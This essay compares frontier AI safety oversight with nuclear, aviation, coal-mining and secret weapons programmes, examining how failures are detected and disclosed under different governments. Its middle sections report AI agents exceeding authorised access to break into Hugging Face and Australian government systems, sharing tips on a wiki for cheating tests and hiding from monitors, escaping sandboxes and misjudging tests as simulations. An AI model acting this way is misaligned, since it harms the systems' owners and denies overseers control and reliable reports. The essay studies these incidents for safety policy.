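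Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI because a single failure in either could cause more damage than any company could pay for. That is a good reason to borrow nuclear liability rules but a weaker one to borrow the nuclear accident record, because a similar scale of harm doesn't make operators behave in similar ways. Dam failures can also kill thousands of people, but that is no reason to expect AI laboratories to behave like dam operators. The features in the table are more useful for forecasting conduct than the size of the possible disaster.

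### Private Chinese developers

Chinese frontier AI resembles the airline and nuclear industries in having few operators. Remler, writing for CNAS, counted at least seven leading developers, few enough for one ministry to know them all. The thousands of organisations that install their models are more like chemical firms, so a model that fails in a hospital may need a different reference class from one that fails in its developer's laboratory.

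Private ownership also makes the developers more like chemical companies. A private company gains from an early launch and doesn't bear most of the harm if an accident spreads. But its engineers can leave, its managers don't depend on promotion within the party, and the state has no need to defend the company's reputation. Beijing might find it easier to expose a fault at a private AI company than at state-owned China Eastern.

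Central attention is high, but attention to an industry doesn't always extend to its safety. Beijing has watched coal closely for decades, and part of that attention has gone into urging mines to produce more. Regulators had already found concealed workings at the Liushenyu mine and fined the company in 2025, but the mine kept operating. The response was far tougher after 82 people died there. Safety checks cut national coal output in June by 9.7% from a year earlier (Mining Weekly, *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident*, 2026). Investigators opened a case against a deputy director of Shanxi's emergency management department (Liang, *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast*, 2026). By mid-July they were also investigating six people at the national mine regulator's Shanxi bureau (Wu, *Six Under Investigation at National Mine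 Safety Administration's Shanxi Bureau*, 2026).

Beijing will give up production for safety, at least temporarily after a disaster. If it treated AI the same way, the first serious accident would lead to a harsh crackdown, but an early warning might lead only to a fine. Whether AI companies would be careful without government pressure depends on what they do in their own laboratories.

Foreign review works differently for AI than for aircraft. No international body inspects Chinese AI laboratories the way International Atomic Energy Agency experts visit reactors, but several Chinese companies release their models' weights, so anyone abroad can test the finished models without permission. This gives outsiders an unusually good view of the product, but not of the training run or of the models a company uses internally. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies in any country may use their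 most advanced systems internally for long periods, with broad permissions, while regulators can't see them. Outsiders would also lose their view of the product if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.

The column on foreign suppliers is the most misleading. Chinese developers have relied heavily on advanced chips designed abroad, just as Chinese airlines rely on Boeing and Airbus. In aviation, this dependence means that safety information is shared in both directions. When a manufacturer discovers a fault, it tells every airline. The recorder from Flight 5735 went to a laboratory in Washington because the aircraft was American, and otherwise the public would probably still not know about the fuel switches. Chip sales include no such arrangement. The seller doesn't learn how a model running on its chips failed, and no foreign investigator has a right to the logs.

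Failures of a released chatbot are easy to see because millions of people use it. When a model acts outside its authorised tasks on a company's own servers, the failure is closer to the Lanzhou leak, because it is invisible at first and no obvious event would prompt the public to ask questions.

Private Chinese AI developers are as few as the airlines, so Beijing could supervise them as closely, but they lack the foreign inspectors, informative suppliers and visible crashes that helped keep the airlines honest. Their safety record should therefore be better than the chemical industry's and worse than the airlines'. That range is wide, and Drexel and Kelley's general picture of a careless country doesn't narrow it.

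### A single state project

China might instead put its best engineers and chips into one national project. In the table's first three columns, that project would closely resemble the civil nuclear industry, with even fewer operators and more attention from top leaders. An optimist could point out that civil nuclear power has one of the best safety records of any Chinese industry.

The likeness between frontier AI and China's civil nuclear industry does not extend to foreign review. China let foreigners review its civil reactors when it was buying reactors from French, Russian and American companies and wanted to sell its own. A national AI project would probably have military uses, which would give Beijing strong reason to keep foreigners out. If China obtained the chips covertly, it also couldn't ask the manufacturer for help.

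A reactor operator in China also answers to a nuclear regulator, which isn't independent of the party but isn't responsible for producing electricity either. It is hard to think of a body that could overrule an AI project the leadership had personally ordered. The people closest to the model would have the strongest incentive to report that it was on schedule, and the leadership would have no other source of information.

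A secret national AI project would almost certainly disclose little about its accidents. China Eastern is under some pressure to be open because it carries ordinary passengers, trades its shares on stock exchanges and flies American aircraft, yet Beijing still withheld the findings on the airline's worst crash. A secret project would face none of those pressures. An analyst could therefore reasonably expect one well-funded state project to have fewer accidents than many hurried companies would, but also expect to hear about a smaller share of them.

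### Closed military programmes

A state that steals the weights of a foreign model is even less likely to run it openly. It can't admit to having the model without admitting to the theft, and if the owner hasn't noticed the theft, publicity would give the owner reason to fix the security flaw that allowed it. The operator would probably be an intelligence agency or a military unit with a small, vetted staff. It would most closely resemble the closed weapons programmes of the Cold War, rather than power stations or airlines.

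| Programme | What happened | Years before the government admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak, Soviet plutonium plant | In 1957 the cooling of a waste tank failed and the tank exploded. Officials moved about 10,000 people from their homes. | About 32 (1989) |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet military laboratory | In 1979 anthrax spores escaped and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed tainted meat. | 13 (1992) |
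| Hanford, American plutonium plant | In 1949 staff deliberately released radioactive iodine over Washington State as an experiment. | 36 (1986) |

Of the three cases, Hanford stayed secret longest, even though the United States was a democracy. It wasn't an accident like the other two, and the release did far less immediate damage than the explosion at Mayak. But the Americans who lived downwind were no better informed than the villagers in the Urals. For decades, elections, courts and newspapers didn't help them, because nobody outside the programme knew what to ask about. Hanford's waste tanks have also leaked, so the two plutonium plants had a hazard in common as well as secrecy.

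The American government released thousands of pages about Hanford because local people and journalists demanded them. The Soviet Union admitted to Mayak only in its last years, and Russia admitted to Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Regime type affected how the truth emerged more than how quickly, so the difference would have been little help to someone who needed to know in 1950.

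The safety records of nuclear submarines suggest that secrecy alone does not explain accidents. Both superpowers ran their submarines as closed military programmes, with similar technology and secrecy, but had very different results. The US Navy says it has never had a reactor accident since its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. The Soviet navy had several, including a loss of coolant in 1961 that killed eight sailors within weeks and an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people.

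Someone who blames the regime can fairly cite the submarines as evidence, but who was in charge also differed. For decades one American organisation, under Admiral Hyman Rickover, controlled the design of the reactors, selected and trained the crews, and inspected the boats. It answered to a civilian agency as well as the navy. If a reactor behaved oddly, the navy could call the people who had designed it. A thief who runs somebody else's model cannot consult its developers.

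### What stolen weights leave behind

Stolen weights keep any good behavior the developers trained into the model, but much of what keeps it safe in daily use is outside the weights.

A secret unit that runs its own copy of a model does not get the monitoring done by the company that owns it. A company that serves a model to millions of people can compare an odd event with everything else it has seen, and may notice after three similar cases that something is wrong. A unit with one copy and a few dozen users has far fewer cases to learn from. It could build its own monitoring, but it would have to decide what to look for without knowing what the company had already found.

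Many filters also stay behind when a model is stolen. The developers may have judged the model safe enough to use only with those filters in place. If so, their published safety assessment describes a different system from the one the thief has.

The third loss is test results. American developers publish some of them, so a thief doesn't start from nothing, but they don't publish everything and may still be testing when the theft happens. If a spy had copied the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra a month before the tests that led OpenAI to shelve its release, his superiors would have had one of the most capable models in the world, no warning about its main fault, and possibly a plan to connect it to military networks.

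Staff knowledge is the hardest to steal or replace. Engineers remember that a model behaved strangely in a certain kind of long task, and that an attempted fix made another problem worse. Much of this is never written down. That helps the owner protect it, but a thief could then run a stolen model without knowing its faults, which puts people nearby at risk.

If the owner finds a serious fault after the theft, it can also correct the model for all its customers, but the correction doesn't reach the stolen copy. An airline that flies an old Boeing still gets Boeing's safety notices, whereas the thief gets only what the owner makes public, and the owner may keep quiet about a fault because an attacker could exploit it.

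The owner of a stolen AI model might manage to give the thief a simple private warning, such as "don't connect it to the internet", but the two sides could not do the months of shared work needed to explain why. Hatz discusses a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complicated safety technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing its own secrets. A company that has just lost its most valuable files to a foreign spy agency would have very little of that trust.

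Nuclear law offers a partial remedy on the developer's side. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if poor security let it happen, and they suggest that AI companies should likewise be liable for downstream harm. Such a rule would give developers a reason to guard their model weights better, but it would not restrain a thief who already had them.

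Bhopal shows how much these surroundings can matter. The American parent company had supplied the basic design, and an Indian subsidiary ran the plant. The tank held the same dangerous chemical as before, but by the night of the leak, managers had shut off the refrigeration that kept it cool, and two other safety systems were out of action. Many of the experienced staff had also gone after years of cost cutting. India's form of government had little to do with any of these changes.

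### Inheritance against national culture

If a careful agency and a careless one had the same stolen model files, both would lack the owner's monitoring, filters, unpublished tests and experienced engineers. The careful agency would test the model for longer before using it, and its staff would be more willing to report faults, but even honest staff couldn't report the results of the owner's unpublished tests, because they would never have seen them.

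Some invented numbers illustrate what the comparison depends on. Suppose a careful developer running its own model has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, careless habits double that chance, and running a model without the people who built it multiplies the chance by five.

| Operator | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Built the model | 1% | 2% |
| Stole the model | 5% | 10% |

With these numbers, a careful thief is more dangerous than a careless developer. If the two multipliers were swapped, culture would matter more. Nobody has measured either, and the second would vary a lot with the thief's abilities. China has several companies that train advanced models and could rebuild many of the missing tests, but a poor dictatorship with no AI industry could not, so its chance of failure would rise much more.

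The loss of the model's builders could still matter less than it seems. An intruder who gets deep enough into a company might take its code, documents and test reports along with the weights. A state might also steal a model mainly to study it or to train its own models, which is less risky than giving it control of anything. And the thief may connect the model to fewer systems than its owner would, since an agency worried about secrecy has reasons to keep the model off the internet.

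The Soviet atomic bomb is a useful precedent because its builders worked partly from stolen American designs. Their first test, in 1949, succeeded, so a thief can learn to operate what he has taken. But a waste tank later exploded at Mayak, the plant that made the plutonium. Spies in search of a bomb had little reason to collect advice on storing waste, and there may have been little good advice to steal, since the American plant at Hanford hadn't solved that problem either. Similarly, if nobody at the leading AI companies knows how to keep a model reliably under control, a thief is missing less knowledge than he would be with a mature technology.

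An operator who downloads an open-weight model is in a better position than one who steals a model. Neither has the staff who built the model, but the downloader can read the documentation, follow what other users report and ask questions in public without revealing a theft. A provincial hospital that installs DeepSeek's model badly is therefore a different kind of operator from a secret unit with a stolen American model, even though neither built its model and both work under the same government.

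Authoritarian states may well be the most likely to run stolen models, because the most capable closed models are American, and China and Russia have large intelligence services. They could then have more accidents, as predicted, but for a reason that has little to do with how they ran their factories. If Chinese companies took the lead and stopped publishing their weights, a secret American unit might be the one running a stolen model without its developer's notes.

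## Who would notice a failure, and who would say so

On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, an employee's contaminated shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The Swedes feared their own plant was leaking, but soon traced the contamination to Chernobyl by studying the wind and identifying the isotopes, as Reason's *Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster* (2026) recounts. Soviet officials had tried to hide the accident. They took 36 hours to order the evacuation of the nearest town, and Mikhail Gorbachev waited weeks to speak about it on television. But they couldn't stop the fallout from reaching Sweden, where it could be identified without Soviet help.

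The KGB, the Soviet secret police, had informers at the Chernobyl plant before the accident. They reported bad concrete and steel in 1973 and "gross violations" of construction and fire-safety standards in 1978, and in 1983 a KGB officer warned of "alarming consequences". These reports stayed secret and changed nothing. The plant's deputy chief engineer later testified that nobody had told him about earlier accidents at similar reactors. This evidence, reported in Reason, an American libertarian magazine, suggests that a state can watch a dangerous plant closely without telling its operators what it has found. It supports that point better than the magazine's broader conclusion that the problem was communism.

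Other countries can detect a nuclear accident from its fallout. An AI failure produces nothing similar, so whether outsiders find out depends much more on who is looking and who is willing to talk.

### Where the evidence goes

A failing model leaves evidence that can be more detailed than anything a reactor leaves, because developers can record each command an agent gives and much of the reasoning behind it. But the logs sit on the developer's own computers, and reading them takes an enormous amount of work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. OpenAI has been reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A small company, or a secret unit with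 a stolen model, might never read its logs, in which case the failure would stay hidden.

Even people who see a sign of failure may mistake it for something else. The best-documented example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because both companies have published accounts of it.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages on a company server and sometimes reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded and crashed the server. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, so they shut it down and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July,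 and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

OpenAI has acknowledged that the managers who dealt with the crash didn't understand how significant the messages were, although another team had seen them nearly six weeks earlier. Nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone was afraid to report them. People saw separate parts of the problem, and each part looked manageable. A laboratory with frightened employees would face the same ordinary confusion, and fear would make it worse.

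Hugging Face made a different and very reasonable mistake. Its monitoring detected the intrusion of 11 to 13 July, and its staff worked out that autonomous AI agents had carried it out, but they assumed that an attacker had sent the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company had informed law enforcement and didn't know which model was involved. The disclosure says that someone might have tricked a commercial model into helping or used an open-weight model without restrictions. It doesn't suggest that the culprit might be a developer who didn't know anything had happened.

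OpenAI then asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report dates this inquiry to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk by the company. On 19 July OpenAI's own tools raised a new alarm, but nobody at first connected it with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because of the attack. The two companies realised only then they were probably investigating the same incident.

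The shared passwords identified the source much as the isotopes did at Forsmark. The Swedes could analyse the isotopes without outside help, but OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare their findings. If OpenAI had been forbidden to contact foreign companies about security problems, or had kept quiet to protect itself, Hugging Face might still be looking for a criminal.

### Tests that look real, and the reverse

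A developer can also miss a failure because, as Bengio and colleagues warned, its model may be able to distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves safely only when it detects a test will pass the test and fail later, so its operators will have a misleading test result.

Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake, mostly treating the systems of real organisations as part of an exercise. The company had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Mythos 5, reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

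These are only three incidents, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from how the models differed. But the incidents do show that a model's assessment of its surroundings can be wrong in either direction. An inspector who watches a model behave well therefore needs to know what that assessment was, and the best evidence is the model's written reasoning. This evidence may be getting weaker. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of its new model Astra revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. If that continues, even a developer that reads all its logs will sometimes miss misbehaviour.

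### How five failures became known

The table gives the dates for the Hugging Face attack and four other cases from 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When and how the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Early signs from late May, link made on 20 July | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI |
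| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, in a later review | 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | May | Unclear | Unclear | By late September, through the press |
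| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | About two months, still active in June | The wiki's moderators, who began deleting pages | Weeks before the press report, according to employees | Early September, from outside researchers and Reuters |

The Google case is the least well documented. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news article about the Australian breach, says Gemini gained access to three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April.

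When agents broke into a system, the speed of disclosure depended heavily on whether the victim noticed. Hugging Face did, and the public knew of the attack within three days. The Medicare breach took about 14 weeks to become public, and the earliest Anthropic incidents took at least three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the Australian hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if his company hadn't reported it. Of the four breached organisations whose awareness is on record, only Hugging Face found the intruder itself, and it is an AI company that uses language models to search its own security data. Most hospitals and ministries are far less well equipped. The German wiki's moderators also noticed the agents, but those agents were writing on pages that anyone could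 read.

The discovery of one case also led to the discovery of others. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, and said the admission was the reason. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review started after the same attack. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, or if officials had told it to stay silent, Anthropic might not have searched its logs and the Australian government might not know about the Medicare breach. Censorship of one accident could therefore conceal several others. This goes further than the disaster amnesia that Drexel and Kelley describe, because even the developers would not know that the other accidents had happened.

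### The Australian and German cases

In the Medicare breach of 18 June US time (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, about 12 weeks after the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

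Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September. A minister's employee suggested involving the institute because someone was bound to ask when it had been told.

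Officials in a democracy evidently also like to choose when bad news comes out. The Australian agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would make anything public without the other's consent. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email. But a senator from outside the government asked for the papers, and the minister had to table them in parliament, so Australians can now read how their officials behaved.

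Ministers had said in September that contacts with three other government websites seemed entirely normal, but by early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state websites. Parliament also questioned OpenAI, and at the hearing on 6 October Kwon apologised and said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* adds that OpenAI had since reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, so public embarrassment seems to have made the company quicker to report.

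In the German case OpenAI did not come forward at all. Its agents had used a nearly abandoned programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents in the site's public history. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site.

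Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which did not address the claim about executives. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. This excuse has some merit, since no American law required a report. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the worst. The European Commission said on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when the report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious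 harm, and a wiki full of agents doesn't fit neatly under either.

These five cases offer little evidence that democratic openness leads to prompt disclosure, but stronger evidence that it helps to have several independent ways to find out about a failure.

### Which routes would survive

| Route | What it achieved in 2026 | Inside an authoritarian state | If the victim is abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
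| Victim | Hugging Face went public within three days | Officials can order a company to keep quiet | Survives, but the victim may not know whose model it was |
| Press and employees | Reuters exposed OpenAI's silence about the wiki | Censors can remove the story and employees risk much more | Foreign journalists can report the victim's side |
| Parliament | Australians questioned OpenAI and obtained official emails | No opposition to demand answers | A foreign parliament can question its own officials, but it can't force the developer to attend |
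| Uninvited investigators | The Nightingale collective read the wiki's edit history | Dangerous for the investigators | Survives wherever the evidence is public |
| Invited investigators | Two non-profits studied a week of the Hugging Face attack | Only with permission from the company and probably the state | No better |
| Company admission | Anthropic reported its own failures | The company might tell the government but not the public | Possible if it wants to keep foreign customers |

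Invited investigators deserve less credit than they usually get. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The review therefore missed part of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The AI researcher David Krueger said that such groups need to stay on good terms with the company if they want access again. An authoritarian state could invite investigators on similar terms without much risk to itself.

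After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer. A Chinese company would have even less reason to answer a foreign legislator, though it might answer if a government threatened to ban its products.

A victim abroad is the closest equivalent to Forsmark, the Swedish plant that detected Chernobyl's fallout. Agents go wherever they expect to find useful data, which in 2026 led OpenAI's agents to Australia and Germany. A Chinese agent could just as easily break into a Singaporean bank, which Chinese censors couldn't silence. But the bank would first have to notice the break-in. Hugging Face noticed its own, but Services Australia and the two victims that Anthropic reached did not notice theirs. And if the agent stayed on Chinese systems, there would be no foreign victim.

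A foreign victim would also probably blame the wrong people. If Hugging Face had traced its intruders to a Chinese address, most people would have assumed that Chinese intelligence was responsible. The Chinese government would have denied it, but because it would also deny a real operation, people abroad would have had little reason to believe the denial. It might not even have known that its denial was true, since OpenAI didn't know about its own agents for a week.

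The Chinese state does have the advantage that it can demand a company's logs whenever it likes. In principle, Beijing could find out about a failure sooner than Canberra did, without waiting for a voluntary email. The KGB's reports on Chernobyl are a reason not to expect too much from this, because knowing about a fault in one company's model doesn't help the state protect anyone at a second company unless it passes the information on.

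Few comparable failures at Chinese companies have become public. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies are debating, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. He may be right, but the lack of public failures is weak evidence when disclosure is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each serious incident at a Chinese company has a 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that five incidents would all stay secret is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the chance of disclosure were 80%, as it might be in a more open country, all five would stay secret only 0.03% of the time. This calculation treats the incidents as independent. In practice, one disclosure often leads to others, so if the first incident stays secret, the rest probably will too, which makes it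 even more likely that none become public.

The United States has more known AI accidents than China partly because people there looked for them, so the difference between the two counts is not a reliable measure of safety.

### Testing a Chinese model from abroad

In one respect, outsiders can see more of Chinese AI than they ever could of Soviet reactors. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight Chinese model and look for faults, before an accident as well as after one, whereas Swedish engineers had no copy of the Chernobyl reactor to test.

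Foreigners have already noticed and reported failures in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly evaluated the model and found it significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the most recent leading models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In early August, the American firm Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox during the firm's tests.

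Reports disagree about who discovered the escape. Frontier Security ran the test, using sandbox software that the UK AI Security Institute had developed, as both RANE (2026) and The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* make clear. There was almost certainly only one escape, although NDTV's wording, that the model had "bypassed a UK AI Security Institute testing sandbox", could suggest that the institute ran the test and perhaps that there was a second escape. The stories would have been easy to confuse, because the institute was also connected with Kimi K3 through the joint evaluation and had reported an incident of its own on 4 August, the day before Frontier Security's announcement. In that incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the institute had deliberately given it access.

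The escape was minor. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* notes that Kimi K3 used a mistake in the sandbox's network setup and, unlike the American models, didn't break into anyone else's systems. Frontier Security warned that other capable models would probably find the same gap. The episode shows that a foreign firm can discover and publish a fault in a Chinese model without asking anyone in China, though it reveals little about Chinese engineering.

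Open weights can also help victims. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, the commercial models it first used refused because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own computers, to help investigate the American failure.

However, foreign testers can't examine models that a developer keeps internal. Most of the Hugging Face attack was carried out by an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few employees used. The problem also developed over weeks, as agents in separate tests found one another's messages and built on them. No outsider with a downloaded copy of a public model would have predicted it. If a Chinese developer had a similar failure with an unreleased model, foreigners could test every model the company had published and find no trace of it.

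Moonshot could also stop publishing its weights, or the Chinese government could tell it to. Outsiders would at least see that change, and it would give them a reason to look more carefully.

### Rulers who believe their own data

So far the people kept uninformed have been the public and foreigners. In *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that rulers may be misled as well. A government that censors its citizens loses an honest source of information about what is going wrong. It may hope to replace that source by using AI to find patterns in the data it collects. But the data come from people who are afraid to speak freely, so the AI's output is flattering to the ruler while seeming objective. He acts on it, his officials adjust what they report, and the next round of data is worse. Farrell, Newman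 and Wallace thought that AI could also harm democracies by worsening polarisation, but that elections and a free press make it harder for a democratic government to ignore contrary evidence.

In coal mining, for example, a model trained on death reports clustered just below China's official ceilings would predict that deaths seldom exceed those ceilings. It might direct inspectors away from the mines that hide deaths most skilfully. This would be a hidden failure of the state, but engineers would find no malfunction in the model because it would accurately predict what officials write down.

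The argument is plausible but easy to overstate. A ruler can order uncensored reports for himself, and some data are hard for officials to falsify, such as satellite images of a flooded mine. A simple statistical forecast would make the same mistake, so the problem is not specific to frontier models, but they could make it worse by writing confident, readable explanations that discourage officials from checking the original reports.

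Direct evidence is scarce. The nearest comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that tested how models advise leaders in invented foreign-policy crises. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that the Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time. The American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did about the same, and DeepSeek came next. In a follow-up study of seven models, DeepSeek stood out for recommending nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios. These results are worrying, but they don't show that censorship caused the bad advice, and the American models' scores on the first test suggest that it can have other causes. A better test of Farrell, Newman and Wallace's argument would compare models trained on censored and uncensored reports of the same events.

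### A channel for reporting incidents

If a Chinese model attacked a foreign company, the two governments would need a way to discuss what had happened before either assumed the worst. CSIS recommended a standing channel for this before Trump met Xi in May 2026, so that leaders could find out whether a strange signal reflected official policy, a machine error or deliberate manipulation. After the two leaders' September summit, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI-related incidents.

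By early October neither government had publicly reported an incident through the channel, and when Xi met Trump in November he was still calling for stronger communication about AI's risks. The precedent isn't encouraging either. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that flew over the United States, Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line. Catherine Thorbecke, who recalls the episode in her Korea Times column, also objects that such a channel is used only after an incident. She would rather have companies and researchers exchange warnings directly.

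A channel between governments also works only if developers find their own failures and tell their governments promptly. If the channel had existed on 13 July and that month's attack had hit a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, an American official could have answered the phone and truthfully said he knew nothing about it. OpenAI made the connection a week later, and only because it contacted the victim. American companies had no legal duty to find and promptly report their failures, and Chinese companies may have good reasons to delay.

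The channel could still help prevent the most dangerous kind of misunderstanding, in which one government mistakes a runaway model for a deliberate attack. Even a slow and partial answer might persuade the other side to wait. But Beijing would have to admit to its main rival that a Chinese company had lost control of a model. After Chernobyl, denial became pointless only once the Swedes had identified the fallout. An American caller with a list of suspicious internet addresses would have much weaker evidence.

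## Rules for known hazards, and hazards nobody yet understands

An incident report helps other developers only if someone can work out from it what they should do differently. Engineers have known for more than a century how to prevent methane explosions in coal mines, but they know only part of how to prevent an AI agent from breaking into another company's systems. A government's power over its companies matters a great deal when there is a rule to enforce, but much less when nobody knows what the rule should be.

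### Gas in a coal mine

Coal releases methane as miners cut it, and a spark can ignite the gas once it makes up about 5% of the air. Mine owners can prevent this by ventilating the tunnels, draining the gas, measuring it constantly and stopping work when the level rises. Methane is a known hazard because engineers understand it well enough for a government to write and enforce rules for controlling it.

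Inspectors can use a meter to check compliance with some of China's gas rules. Under a standard in force since July 2008, a mine may have to install drainage works if more than 5 cubic metres of gas a minute flow from one coal face, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *Emission Standard of Coalbed Methane/Coal Mine Gas (trial)*. Owners who neglected safety could lose their mines or go to prison. *Government Issues New Coal Mine Provisions as Mining Fatalities Increase*, from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, reported that courts had jailed seven mine heads for three to six years over accidents that killed 249 people. The government also planned to close 2,652 small mines in 2006. It raised the compensation owed for each death, and a boom in coal prices gave owners the money for equipment.

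*Impact of Gas Control Policy on the Gas Accidents in Coal Mine* (Ke and Wang, 2021) found that gas still caused the largest share of deaths in Chinese coal mines between 2003 and 2018, even as the mines became safer. Pressure on officials seems to have contributed to the improvement. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) reported that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives. Those officials also had more reason to hide deaths, so some of the extra improvement may not be real. Even so, China made its mines much safer mostly by forcing owners to do what engineers already recommended.

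### The control rods at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactors, a Soviet type called the RBMK, had a defect that their designers knew about but their operators apparently didn't. Operators slow a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. In an RBMK, most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. Water also absorbs neutrons, so the graphite kept it out of the space left when operators raised a rod.

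With a rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. If the operators then pressed the emergency stop, the rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom before any absorber arrived. The emergency stop could therefore speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core for the first few seconds.

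This did no harm while enough other rods were already partly inserted. According to a Soviet commission's report in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an emergency stop strongly reduced the reaction when this margin was equivalent to about 30 rods. With a margin of 15 rods, it reduced the reaction only weakly for the first six seconds, and with 7 it made the reaction accelerate for the first eight seconds.

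Engineers measured the effect in late 1983, when they started up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, which later exploded. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes. In a letter dated February 1984, his institute called the effect "a known phenomenon", suggested several redesigns, and proposed that operators leave no more than 150 rods fully raised. Chernobyl's director was on the mailing list for the letter, which is available in a volunteer's translation on the hobby website Forgotten Chernobyl.

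Nobody redesigned the rods or adopted the limit, and the commission later found that even the limit would have allowed a dangerously small margin. Many people in the Soviet industry thought the conditions for an accident would never arise. The IAEA's advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". After the disaster, engineers developed an emergency system that inserted its rods in 2.5 seconds, which suggests a remedy had been feasible.

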